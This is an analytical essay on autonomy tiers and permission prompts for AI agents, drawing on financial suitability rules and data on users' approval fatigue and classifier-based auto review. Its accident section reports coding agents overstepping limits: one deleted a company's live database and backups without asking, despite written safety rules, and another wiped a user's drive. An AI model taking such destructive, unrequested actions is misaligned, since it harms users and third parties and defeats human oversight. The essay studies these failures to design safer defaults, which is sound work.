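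ESMA also wants firms to ask clients how large a loss they would accept over a given period, instead of asking them to rate their own risk tolerance. This is in some tension with evidence that people's self-ratings are steadier than their choices between lotteries. But the question about losses is also a self-report, with the advantage that the client and the firm both know what "10%" means. Like other questions about hypothetical losses, it may understate how cautious people would be about large real ones.

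ESMA also recommends that clients generally shouldn't be able to skip questions, particularly about their finances, because the firm needs the information. But if a form has no "I don't know" option, some people will choose the middle answer and end up like Anna. A provider should include that option, give it no score and respond by explaining the question.

For an agent that sorts email, a question in ESMA's style might be: "The agent will archive about 200 messages a week. How many could it archive by mistake before you would want it to ask first?" The options could be none, one, five and twenty. A separate question would cover sending messages, since a sent message is harder to recover than a wrongly archived one.

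### A tier that users can check

Here is an invented description of a tier, with most of the faults that the FSA found:

> Balanced. Ideal for confident users. Your assistant takes care of routine email and checks with you about anything important.

The name tells the user nothing, "confident" flatters her, and she and the provider may disagree about what is routine or important. If the assistant declines a meeting without asking, she can't tell whether it broke the rules of the tier. A better version, also with invented details, might read:

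> **Files mail, asks before sending.** The assistant labels and archives messages and writes drafts without asking. It asks before it sends anything or answers an invitation. It cannot delete mail. You can undo any filing from the activity log for 30 days. In 31 of 1,000 inboxes tested in October 2026, it archived a message that needed a reply. The next tier up also sends replies to people you have written to before.

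The user can check nearly all of this against the activity log. From the last sentence, she can learn how large the step to the next tier is, which she couldn't learn from a list of names. She can also compare the number of mistakes with her own experience, although her inbox may be harder than the ones in the tests.

The provider should still test whether people understand the description. It could adapt the Heidelberg method by listing 20 actions, such as archiving an invoice or declining a meeting, and having people who have read the description mark the ones the agent would take without asking. It can then compare their answers with what the agent does. Someone who gets an unexpected prompt loses a few seconds, but someone who expects a prompt that never comes may learn about the action only when a client replies to it. If more than a few readers wrongly expect a prompt before an action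 that nobody can undo, the provider should rewrite the description or add the prompt.

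## Setting the default and watching what users do

A provider has to decide which tier applies to users who never choose one. Until August 2026, new Claude Code sessions started in Manual mode, so if someone was on a looser setting, they or their employer had changed it. Records from that period are the best available evidence of how much autonomy people give an agent when they have to loosen the setting themselves.

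### Experienced users loosen the settings

In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of millions of interactions with its models, which The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They stopped it in about 9% of turns (the work it does between a user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

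Anthropic concludes that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

The rise in interruptions is weak evidence that experienced users are watching closely. A user who sees a prompt for every command can stop the agent by refusing one, but once she turns the prompts off, she can stop it only by interrupting. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns alone. The most common reason it lists for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of those corrections may have stopped something harmful,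 but none of the listed reasons is specifically about danger.

New and experienced users may also be different kinds of people. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so a user would have needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time Anthropic published the figures. People who used the agent that heavily may have been willing to let it run from the start.

By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Such a rule can be narrow and cover only a tool for tidying code, for example. But Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% who allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Users who write such broad rules may not realise how much they permit. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point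 turned on Bypass permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Some of those sessions probably ran inside isolated containers, where Anthropic considers the mode acceptable.

Independent research confirms that people differ widely in how much autonomy they allow. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September, who rated how independently their agents worked in 11 activities from 1 to 5. For testing, 53% chose one of the top two ratings, compared with 34% for planning. Ratings for every activity spanned the full scale. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%.

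This supports giving people a choice. Separate settings for each kind of work may still be useful, even though the activity mattered so little on average. About 70% of the variance remains unexplained, and some of it may come from developers who trust their agents with different things. If one developer allows full autonomy in testing and none in documentation, while a colleague does the reverse, an average would hide the difference, but separate settings would suit them both.

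### What an approval rate leaves out

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click through without reading.

The approval rate alone can't establish that. If 99 of every 100 prompts are for harmless commands, someone who judges every prompt correctly will approve 99% of them, which is more than real users do. Rejecting a plan doesn't usually mean that the plan was dangerous, either. The user may want the work done another way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, reports that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Users are likely to have more to say about a plan than about a command, which is a reason for providers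 to have agents stop for approval at the plan.

Users' own accounts are more damaging. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission prompts. Just under half said they read the prompts carefully. A third said they skim them, a fifth approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so they are probably less careful than these figures suggest.

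In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven kinds of action, including reading secret files and running destructive commands, without close review. The rate was only slightly lower among developers who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code (61%) than among the rest (67%). Careful reviewers may assume they'll catch any problem when they read the finished code, but the code won't show that the agent deleted a database.

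Developers who knew about the danger weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users may hear about more problems and click through more prompts, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Both surveys relied on volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for all developers, but they suggest that a provider can't fix inattention by adding a warning to the menu.

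### A planted command

To find out which dangerous commands people miss, Anthropic hired a research vendor to run a study with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not that it was interested in their approvals. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode.

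The testers refused 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic's totals are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would have stopped six more commands, and 110 would have got past both.

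The classifier reaches 89% without blocking nearly everything. In an earlier test on 10,000 actions taken by its own employees' agents, Anthropic found that the classifier blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones.

Testers refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as their sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Some of this fall may be because people who click quickly get through more prompts, so the testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been careless from the start.

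The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss, but it is probably smaller in ordinary use. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a deleted folder and some reason to finish quickly. A programmer whose own files are at stake may read more closely. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and a classifier probably handles those better than the ambiguous cases that agents produce in practice. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

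Anthropic commissioned the study and supplies both the agent and the classifier, so it had a commercial interest in the result. It offers a second comparison, from real sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose auto mode themselves at that time, and they may have chosen it for safer work.

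Users paid much more attention in an independent experiment. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people in the US who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

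Several differences could explain why Yan's participants did so much better than the 1,053 testers. Yan described each action in plain language, and the participants had nothing else to do. More than a third of their prompts should have been refused, whereas the testers saw one bad command in a whole session of routine ones. Yan's participants also faced only 18 prompts, so they had little time to tire. The 59.6% may understate their attention, because 88% of them let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call the user hadn't requested but many people would welcome.

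### When a prompt is worth its cost

The chance that a user notices a mistake matters because a prompt she doesn't read protects nobody. A provider can estimate the value of a prompt as follows:

value of asking = p × q × L

Here p is the chance that the action is a mistake, q is the chance that the user notices and refuses it, and L is the loss if it goes ahead. The agent should ask when this value exceeds the loss from interrupting the user.

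Suppose a command has a 1% chance of destroying work worth $500, and answering the prompt costs the user $1 of her time. If she would notice 90% of mistakes, the prompt is worth 0.01 × 0.9 × $500 = $4.50, and the agent should ask. If she would notice only 13.6%, like the average tester, the prompt is worth $0.68, which is less than it costs, even though the command is just as dangerous.

| Chance that the user notices (q) | Value of the prompt | Smallest loss that justifies a $1 prompt |
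|---|---|---|
| 90%, an invented careful reader | $4.50 | $111 |
| 59.6%, people who approved every action in Yan's experiment | $2.98 | $168 |
| 17%, Anthropic's testers early in a session | $0.85 | $588 |
| 13.6%, the same testers on average | $0.68 | $735 |
| 5%, the same testers after 50 or more prompts | $0.25 | $2,000 |

The last column assumes the same 1% chance of a mistake. A user who has stopped reading prompts should get one only when thousands of dollars are at stake, while a careful user benefits from prompts about fairly small losses.

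The calculation overstates the value of prompts because it treats each one separately. If people become less attentive as prompts accumulate, each extra prompt lowers q for later ones. A prompt worth $1.10 on its own may therefore do more harm than good. The cost of interrupting also varies. It may be a dollar when the user is at her desk, but if she has gone to lunch, the agent waits for an hour.

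With an automatic check, an agent can ask the user only about actions that look like mistakes. If 100 of 10,000 actions are mistakes and the check performs as it did in Anthropic's tests, it flags 89 of the mistakes and about 40 harmless actions. The user then sees about 129 prompts instead of 10,000, and more than two thirds of those prompts concern real mistakes. Even if she is no more attentive than the testers, each prompt is worth about $50.

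But asking the user still stops far fewer mistakes than blocking the flagged actions. The testers refused only 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier would have blocked. At that rate, the user would stop about 13 of the 89 flagged mistakes. She would probably look harder at such rare prompts, though. In another version of Yan's experiment, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. Participants refused those seven 53.9% of the time. At that rate, she would stop about 48 of the 89.

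GitHub Copilot's assisted option passes flagged actions to the user, which respects her judgement but depends on her attention. Claude Code's auto mode usually blocks them, which protects an inattentive user better but sometimes refuses what she wanted. Asking is probably good enough when she could easily undo a mistake. When nobody could undo it, the numbers support blocking unless she has named that particular action in her request.

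### Trust or fatigue

The drift towards looser settings has two plausible explanations: users learn from experience that the agent rarely makes serious mistakes, or they tire of prompts. In the formula, a user who has learned to trust the agent knows that p is low, while a tired user has let q fall and p hasn't changed. Prompts become less useful in both cases, but if the user is merely tired, the agent still makes as many mistakes as before and something else has to catch them.

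Some of the evidence suggests that users have good reason to trust agents. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's staff doubled, and the average number of times a person intervened fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Knowledgeable users also seem to have good reason to delegate more. In Anthropic's analysis of expertise, a prompt from an expert typically led the agent to take about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Sessions by people with at least intermediate knowledge of the task ended in verified success 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. However, expertise here means knowledge of the subject, and an expert may have little experience with the agent.

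In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57% of respondents said they were more willing to grant permission when they trusted the tool or its maker. About 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Skimming routine prompts to save attention for risky ones would be sensible if it worked.

The planted commands suggest that approving a request often isn't a sign of trust in the agent. Anyone who read one of these commands properly should have refused it, however much they trusted the agent. Trust may even lead people to stop reading, since after 50 harmless prompts in a row they learn that reading the next one is a waste of time. Some of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees approved requests without having decided that the agent deserved more freedom. One had worried about permissions at first, but saw so many similar requests that "after that, I stopped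 caring". Others approved requests without much thought because they had a deadline.

Wu and colleagues looked for signs that people who gave their agents more autonomy compensated with other precautions, and found none. Developers who granted more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. People who had worked out that a looser setting was safe for them might also skip safeguards, but the pattern looks more like a general habit of letting agents act with little checking.

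Fatigue better explains what happens within a working day. For the change over months, both explanations are probably partly right, and usage records can't separate them because trusting users and tired users both click approve. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against systems that treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. A provider could learn more from how long people take to answer, since someone who approves a ten-line command in half a second hasn't read it. It could also ask people about their settings when they aren't in the middle of a task. Users who trust the agent will confirm that they want fewer prompts, but tired users may say they want better prompts instead.

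A tier with tiresome prompts can also lead people to skip the moderate tiers and turn off checks. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompts were leading its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. If a cautious default leads people to start a quarter of sessions with no checks, it may protect them less than a moderate default they would keep.

### Automatic review becomes the default

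People tend to keep the defaults they are given, and the classic evidence comes from finance. Madrian and Shea, in *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), studied a US company that began to enrol new employees in its retirement plan automatically. Many more new employees took part, and many kept the contribution rate and fund that the company had set, although few earlier employees had picked that combination. Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as advice from their employer.

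The same could happen with autonomy tiers. A user who finds her new assistant set to Auto may reasonably assume that its maker considers Auto right for her. An adviser who made such a recommendation would first have to learn her circumstances, but a default applies to everyone.

Programmers are likely to change default settings more often than the public does. Only 27% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey usually kept their tool's default model, and many Claude Code users had clearly changed the default permissions. Yet even among experienced users, most sessions ran without full automatic approval. Turning it on takes one key press, so effort can't explain much of this, though some of those users doubtless wanted the prompts.

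When Anthropic made automatic review the default in Claude Code in August 2026, it also stopped charging users on the affected plans for the classifier's extra computation, which removed one reason to stay in Manual. In late October, it began extending the default to most of its Claude apps on the same plans. The published tests cover only Claude Code, but the other apps also serve people who never see a shell command. Yan's experiment is closer to their situation. Automatic review cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10, and participants blocked nearly as many unwanted actions as people who were asked to approve every action. But Yan's reviewer passed doubtful actions to the user, so the experiment provides little evidence about a check that blocks them.

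OpenAI has drawn a different conclusion from a similar product. OpenAI's Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe automatic review in Codex as "a safer default" and report that it stops for human approval about 200 times less often than manual mode. The company still advises people to start with Ask for approval.

The tests also complicate Buchak's Risk Principle, which favours a cautious default for users whose attitudes are unknown. If typical users miss most dangerous commands, automatic review is more cautious in its results than manual approval, even though manual approval asks users the most. Manual approval may be more cautious for a user who reads everything. Anthropic wrote in March that automatic review is "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A provider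 that doesn't know which kind of user it has should probably start her on automatic review, with hard limits on irreversible actions, and tell her when manual review is worth the effort.

This default may well be safer, but it weakens the claim that users choose their tier. Before August, a session in auto mode was a sign that somebody wanted it. Now it may mean only that the user left the settings alone, so the provider can no longer treat her tier as evidence of her preference. She is also less responsible for what goes wrong, because she never agreed to the tier. Some employers had already made the choice for their staff. The healthcare company Garner Health, for instance, set auto mode as the default for all 550 of its employees.

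Even users who open the menu have limited options. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June. They found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could neither inspect nor control.

A provider could remove the default and make everyone choose a tier at the start, but people seem poorly equipped to make that choice. Wu and colleagues piloted their survey with the five levels of autonomy that Feng and colleagues had proposed, from operator to observer. Participants found the levels hard and slow to interpret, so the team replaced them with a simple scale.

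In Yan's experiment, one group had to set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed those decisions until the prompts came. They then approved two thirds of the actions that went too far. Overall, they blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who decided on each action as it came up, yet they felt about as much in control as everyone else did. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

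After a few weeks of use, a provider could ask each user whether she wants to keep her tier, and a yes would count as choosing it. By then she would have something to base the decision on, because the provider could show her how many actions its check had blocked, how many of those she had then allowed, and what she had undone afterwards.

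## Checking what the user can afford to lose

When a user confirms that she wants the loosest tier, she tells the provider how much risk she is willing to take, but not whether she could cope with the loss. If the agent works in the folder that holds the only copy of her thesis, one bad command could destroy three years of her work, even if she was comfortable with the risk.

Financial firms have often made the same omission. The FCA's predecessor complained in 2011 that many advisers neglected capacity for loss. CSA and CIRO's *Client Focused Reforms* (2025), a review of 105 firms by Canada's securities regulators, found that many lacked an adequate way to assess both tolerance and capacity. Some still asked only about tolerance, nearly four years after the rules began to require both.

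### The lower of the two

CSA and CIRO tell firms to assess tolerance and capacity separately, and to base the client's risk profile on the lower result. A firm that departs from this has to document its reasons. For an agent, the rule would be:

tier granted = the lower of the tier the user wants and the tier she can bear

Averaging a user's willingness to take risks with their capacity to bear losses would repeat the mistake that got Dev rated aggressive even though he couldn't bear a large loss. Extra willingness doesn't make up for missing capacity, because it doesn't help the user replace a lost file.

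Under the same rule, a user with excellent backups who wants to approve everything gets the cautious tier, since she gives up only some of her own time. Checking capacity also compensates for errors in stated preferences, because people tend to underestimate how cautious they would be about a large real loss.

CFA Institute's *Investment Risk Profiling* (2020), a guide for advisers, adds a third factor, the risk a client needs to take. Someone who saves $75,000 a year and wants $3.5 million in 20 years needs a return of about 8.18% a year, which she won't get from cash. But needing the return doesn't make her better able to survive a market crash, and the guide notes that ability often limits what a client can aim for. Similarly, a programmer who must finish a job by Monday may need an agent that works all weekend, but the deadline doesn't make her database easier to replace.

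### Facts that a provider can check

A financial firm depends heavily on what clients say about their money, and the answers can be too vague to use. CSA and CIRO give the example of a client who reports financial assets between $1 million and $5 million. A $400,000 investment could be from 8% to 40% of those assets.

Much of an agent user's capacity for loss depends on technical facts that software can often check directly. The table lists what a provider could look for.

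| Fact | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | The user ticks "I have backups" | A recent copy that the agent can't delete, from which someone has restored a file |
| Undo | The service has a recycle bin | Whatever the agent deletes stays recoverable for a stated period |
| Separate test system | The user says the job is only a test | The agent's passwords and keys don't work on the live system |
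| Spending cap | The instructions mention a budget | The payment card refuses anything above the limit |
| Other people's data | The user says nothing is confidential | A list of the accounts and folders that the agent can open |

Codex already makes a simple check of this kind when it looks for version control before recommending a tier. But version control can restore only changes the user has recorded. It usually doesn't cover a database, and if the history is on the same disk as the files, a command that wipes the disk destroys both.

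The provider still has to ask the user some questions. CSA and CIRO found that some firms accepted clients' ratings of their own capacity without checking them, while others worked out capacity from clients' finances without asking the clients. A program can find the date of the last backup, but it can't determine that one folder contains the only recordings of somebody's grandmother. A provider should therefore ask whether the agent can reach anything that the user couldn't replace.

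Capacity for loss also changes. Canadian firms must update a client's information at least every 12 months if they manage her account, at least every 36 months in most other cases, and sooner if they learn of a significant change. An agent user's capacity can change within a minute, when she connects her bank account or a company server, so the provider should repeat the check each time she connects one.

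### Two users who want the same tier

Lena and Omar, two invented users, give identical answers about risk, and both ask for the aggressive tier.

| | Lena | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent works on | A test copy of an online shop, with made-up customers | The live booking database of a small hotel chain |
| What it can reach | Only the copy | Everything in the database, including guests' details |
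| Last backup | None needed; a script rebuilds the copy in ten minutes | A week old, and nobody has tried restoring it |
| Loss if the agent wipes the data | Ten minutes | At 60 bookings a day, at least 420 bookings |

Suppose each of them gives the agent 20 tasks a day, or 5,000 in a working year, and one task in 10,000 ends with the agent wiping the data. Each then has about a 39% chance of at least one such accident that year. Lena would hardly notice one. If each missing booking costs $80 to fix, Omar would lose $33,600, and more if the old backup doesn't work.

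Under the lower-of-two rule, Lena gets the aggressive tier, but Omar doesn't get it for the live database. A permission prompt wouldn't help him much, since people approve most of the dangerous commands they see. The provider should instead block the agent from deleting or overwriting live bookings.

Omar can then increase his capacity, probably in an afternoon. If he sets up hourly backups in a separate account and tests them, the most he can lose falls from 420 bookings to about three. If he also makes a test copy without the guests' details, he can run the agent there on the aggressive tier and apply the finished changes to the live system himself.

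A financial adviser can't give a client more savings so that she can afford a bolder portfolio, but an agent's provider can often help a user make a backup. If the provider refuses a user the tier she wants, it can therefore tell her how to qualify for it. But a backup can't undo the agent emailing the guests' details to a stranger, so Omar has to restrict what the agent can open and send.

### What users had lost, and what they had saved

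Two recent accidents show why a provider should check these facts instead of relying on the user's description.

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental companies. According to Notebookcheck, the founder, Jer Crane, had given the agent a routine task in a staging environment, a test version of the live system. When the agent ran into a problem with its credentials, it sent a deletion command to the company's cloud provider, Railway, without asking first. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the command also deleted the backups and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

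It is unclear which approval setting was on in Cursor, or who had chosen it. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* traces the failure to the agent's production-level access, which let it act on the live system. The agent also broke its written safety rules.

If a questionnaire had asked Crane whether the agent was working on a test system and whether the company had backups, he could have truthfully answered yes to both. Neither answer would have revealed the danger, because the agent had access beyond the test system and the backups weren't safe from it.

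Asking whether deletions could be undone would have been just as misleading. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the company designed its user interface so that destructive actions were hard to do by accident and easy to reverse. On its dashboard, a deletion took effect only after 48 hours. But Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* quotes Railway's admission that deletions through its API, the interface that programs use, were immediate and permanent. Railway eventually recovered the data and has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API. That change increased the capacity for loss of all its customers, including those who never look at an agent's settings.

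The other accident happened on 27 November 2025 to a user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool. How-To Geek's *Google Antigravity IDE deleted someone’s entire drive* (2025) identifies him as Tassos M, a photographer and graphic designer who wanted a simple program for rating and sorting photos. He asked the agent to clear the project's cache, which holds temporary files. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*, the agent reportedly ran a command that deleted his entire D: drive, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

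TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* identifies the setting as Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without waiting for approval. It is unclear how deliberately the developer chose it. But he had backed up most of the lost files on another drive, as Slashdot's *Google's Vibe Coding Platform Deletes Entire Drive* (2025) reports.

The photographer was better able to bear the worst result than the software company, because his second copy was somewhere the agent didn't touch. A provider that judged the two by their expertise would probably still have trusted the company with more autonomy. Both stories come largely from the people affected and don't show how often such accidents happen, but they suggest that judging a user's experience is a poor substitute for checking where the backups are.

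### How brokers approve options traders

The closest financial precedent for such a check is how US brokers decide who may trade options. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and a put option gives the right to sell one. Customers often trade options through an app without advice, but the broker must approve each customer before accepting her first options order, according to *Regulatory Notice 21-15* (2021) from FINRA, the self-regulatory body that oversees US brokers.

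A broker can approve a customer for some kinds of options trade and refuse others. FINRA lists four, which differ greatly in how much a customer can lose:

| Type of trade | What the customer does | The most she can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Buying calls and puts | Pays for the right to buy or sell shares | What she paid |
| Covered call writing | Sells someone the right to buy shares she owns | Nearly the full value of the shares |
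| Spreads | Buys one option and sells a related one | Usually an amount fixed at the start |
| Uncovered writing | Sells options without holding anything to offset the risk | For calls, there is no limit |

Suppose a call covers 100 shares at $50 each and costs $300. The buyer can lose only the $300. A customer who sells the call without owning the shares receives $300, but if the price rises to $120, she loses $6,700, plus another $100 for every further dollar the price rises. FINRA requires brokers to apply specific criteria before they let anyone sell calls this way, and to give the customer a special written statement.

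To decide whether to approve a customer, the broker must ask about her knowledge, experience, age, finances and objectives. If she refuses to answer a question, the broker must record the refusal and take it into account. It may also require a minimum balance or limit the size of her trades. After approving her, it must keep reviewing her account for signs of trouble, such as large losses or too much money in one position.

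The rules for checking her answers are weaker. The broker must send her its record of her background and finances so that she can correct it, but if she doesn't reply, the record counts as verified. This won't catch a customer who lied, though it may catch an honest mistake.

### Robinhood's approval bots

Robinhood, a trading app, began offering options in December 2017 and left most approvals to software it called "option account approval bots", with only limited oversight from senior staff. In June 2021, FINRA announced that the bots had often approved customers whose information was inconsistent or illogical. Thousands of the approved customers either didn't meet Robinhood's own criteria or had accounts with warning signs that options might not be appropriate for them.

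FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay about $12.6 million in restitution, plus interest. It was the largest financial penalty FINRA had ever imposed. Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the findings. The penalty also covered several other failures, so it doesn't show what the bad approvals alone would have cost the firm. Nearly all of the restitution was for customers whom Robinhood had misinformed (more than $7 million) or who were affected by outages (more than $5 million).

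Some of the false information concerned whether customers could trade on margin (with borrowed money). One customer who had turned margin off died by suicide in June 2020. He left a note saying he did not understand how he could have used margin, because he believed he had never turned it on. A provider that lets users turn off a risk has to make sure it stays off and that the screen shows their true position.

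Customers can also get past an automated check by changing their answers. In August 2021, FINRA began examining how a range of firms approved options accounts. FINRA (2022) suggested that firms ask themselves whether they notice when a 21-year-old claims ten years of options experience, and whether they compare a rejected customer's new application with the old one, impose a waiting period or have a person review the new one. The examination ended in August 2025, after leading to four enforcement actions. In one case that grew out of it, TD Ameritrade's system rejected a customer twice for having too little experience, then approved his third application the same day because he claimed more.

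In *Regulatory Notice 22-08* (2022), FINRA invited comments on whether a regulatory framework dating from when most people invested through professionals still suits complex products and options traded on self-directed platforms.

### Tests that give away the answers

Options approval takes account of a customer's finances, which an appropriateness test leaves out. The UK requires such a test before a firm sells cryptoassets to an ordinary customer, and if she fails, the firm must not let her continue. Under separate rules on capacity for loss, ordinary investors must declare that they won't put more than 10% of their net assets into high-risk investments. New customers must also wait at least 24 hours before seeing an offer to invest.

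The FCA's *Assessing firms’ compliance with ‘back end’ cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024) describes how a sample of firms applied these rules. Customers could guess the answers to some tests because the wrong options were plainly absurd, the right one was always much longer, or "all of the above" was correct every time it appeared. Some firms gave customers points for saying that they knew a lot. Others drew questions at random from a single list, so a customer might get several on one topic and none on another equally important one.

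Firms also coached customers through the declaration about their finances. If a customer entered a figure outside the permitted range, a message encouraged her to change it to one that fitted. The systems didn't record the original figure, so nobody could later tell whether she had corrected a typing error or made up a number. In better examples, firms told customers about the problem only after they had submitted the form, and recorded any change.

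All the firms locked customers out for at least 24 hours after two failures in a row, as the rules require, and most made people who kept failing wait longer. Some eventually refused further attempts, while others set no limit. Some reused questions with the answers reworded or reordered.

A test is easier to pass by guessing when some answers are obviously wrong, and easier still when people can also retake it. For example, if a test has ten questions with three plausible answers each and a pass mark of eight, someone who knows nothing about cryptoassets and guesses every answer passes about 0.3% of the time. If she can rule out one obviously silly answer to each question, her chance rises to about 5%. If she can also take ten different versions of the test, she has a 43% chance of passing at least one.

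The FCA praises firms whose tests include key questions that customers must get right, and one firm that set a separate test for each of two types of asset. Agent providers could copy both ideas. A user who wants the agent to handle payments should have to show that she understands payments, and a good score on questions about file edits shouldn't make up for wrongly believing that she can recall a bank transfer.

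A practical test would be even better where possible. The provider could have the agent delete a file from a practice folder, then ask the user to restore it from her backup. She can't pass by guessing, and the test checks both whether the backup works and whether she knows how to use it.

### Competent users and false answers

Any such gate will sometimes misjudge people. An engineer with 20 years' experience may have to prove that she can look after her own files, while a beginner searches online for the answers that unlock the loosest tier. Looking up the answers does further harm, because the provider then has a record listing the beginner as an expert. The options and crypto cases suggest that this objection is largely correct for gates that rely on self-reporting.

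It is much weaker against gates that depend on facts. A customer whose broker tells him that three years' experience would have been enough may claim three years on the next form, but a user who is told she needs a separate backup will usually find it easiest to make one. Providers should therefore tell users what unlocks a tier when meeting the requirement makes them safer, and avoid hinting at the right answer when users only have to claim something. Some users will still cheat, for example by pointing the check at an empty backup folder, but asking them to restore a file would expose that.

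Checking facts is also fairer to competent users, who don't have to prove their experience and may already have everything the provider is looking for. The check will still make mistakes, for example when an expert keeps her backups in a system that the provider's software doesn't recognise. She should be able to override the refusal by stating what she could lose and how she would recover it, much as Canadian firms may depart from the lower-of-two rule if they document why. The override should lapse when she connects something new, and it shouldn't cover other people's data, because she can't accept a loss on their behalf.

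A gate can also drive people to less safe alternatives. Gusto's engineers had started to bypass permission checks altogether because the prompts annoyed them, and a user who can't get the tier she wants may do the same or switch to a provider that checks nothing. The best protection is to restrict as little as possible. Brokers can bar a customer from writing uncovered options and still let her buy options. Likewise, a provider can stop Omar's agent from deleting live bookings and give him the aggressive tier for everything else he could stand to lose.

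## Limiting tiers that put other people at risk

Omar can accept the risk of losing his own bookings, but the guests at his hotels never chose a tier. Even if he passes every check on what he wants, what he understands and how much loss he can bear, his agent could still email guests' details to a stranger.

Suitability rules don't protect outsiders either, but this matters less in finance, because most of the loss from a collapsing portfolio falls on the customer who agreed to the risk. An agent's mistakes often harm outsiders, such as the colleagues whose branches it deletes. Clatterbuck et al. treat alignment as a relationship among an AI, its user, its developer and society. They warn that an agent may threaten society because its developer matched it to a reckless user.

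### How assertively a car may drive

Many Tesla drivers already choose how aggressively their car drives around other people. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver supervises. In early versions, drivers who selected the "Average" or "Assertive" driving profile allowed the car to roll through some stop signs, according to The Drive's *Tesla recalls 54000 cars with FSD Beta for rolling through stop signs*.

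Tesla described the function in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The car rolled through a junction only when seven conditions held. The driver had to have enabled the function in the profile settings. The junction had to have stop signs on every road and no speed limit above 30 mph on any of them. The car had to be approaching at under 5.6 mph with good visibility, and had to detect no relevant moving cars nearby and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists.

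Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. But after two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, it recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled the function in all of them with a software update, because entering a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision. The recall made no exception for careful drivers or those happy to take the risk. There was no reason to exempt them, since a driver's attitude to risk doesn't protect a cyclist crossing in front of the car.

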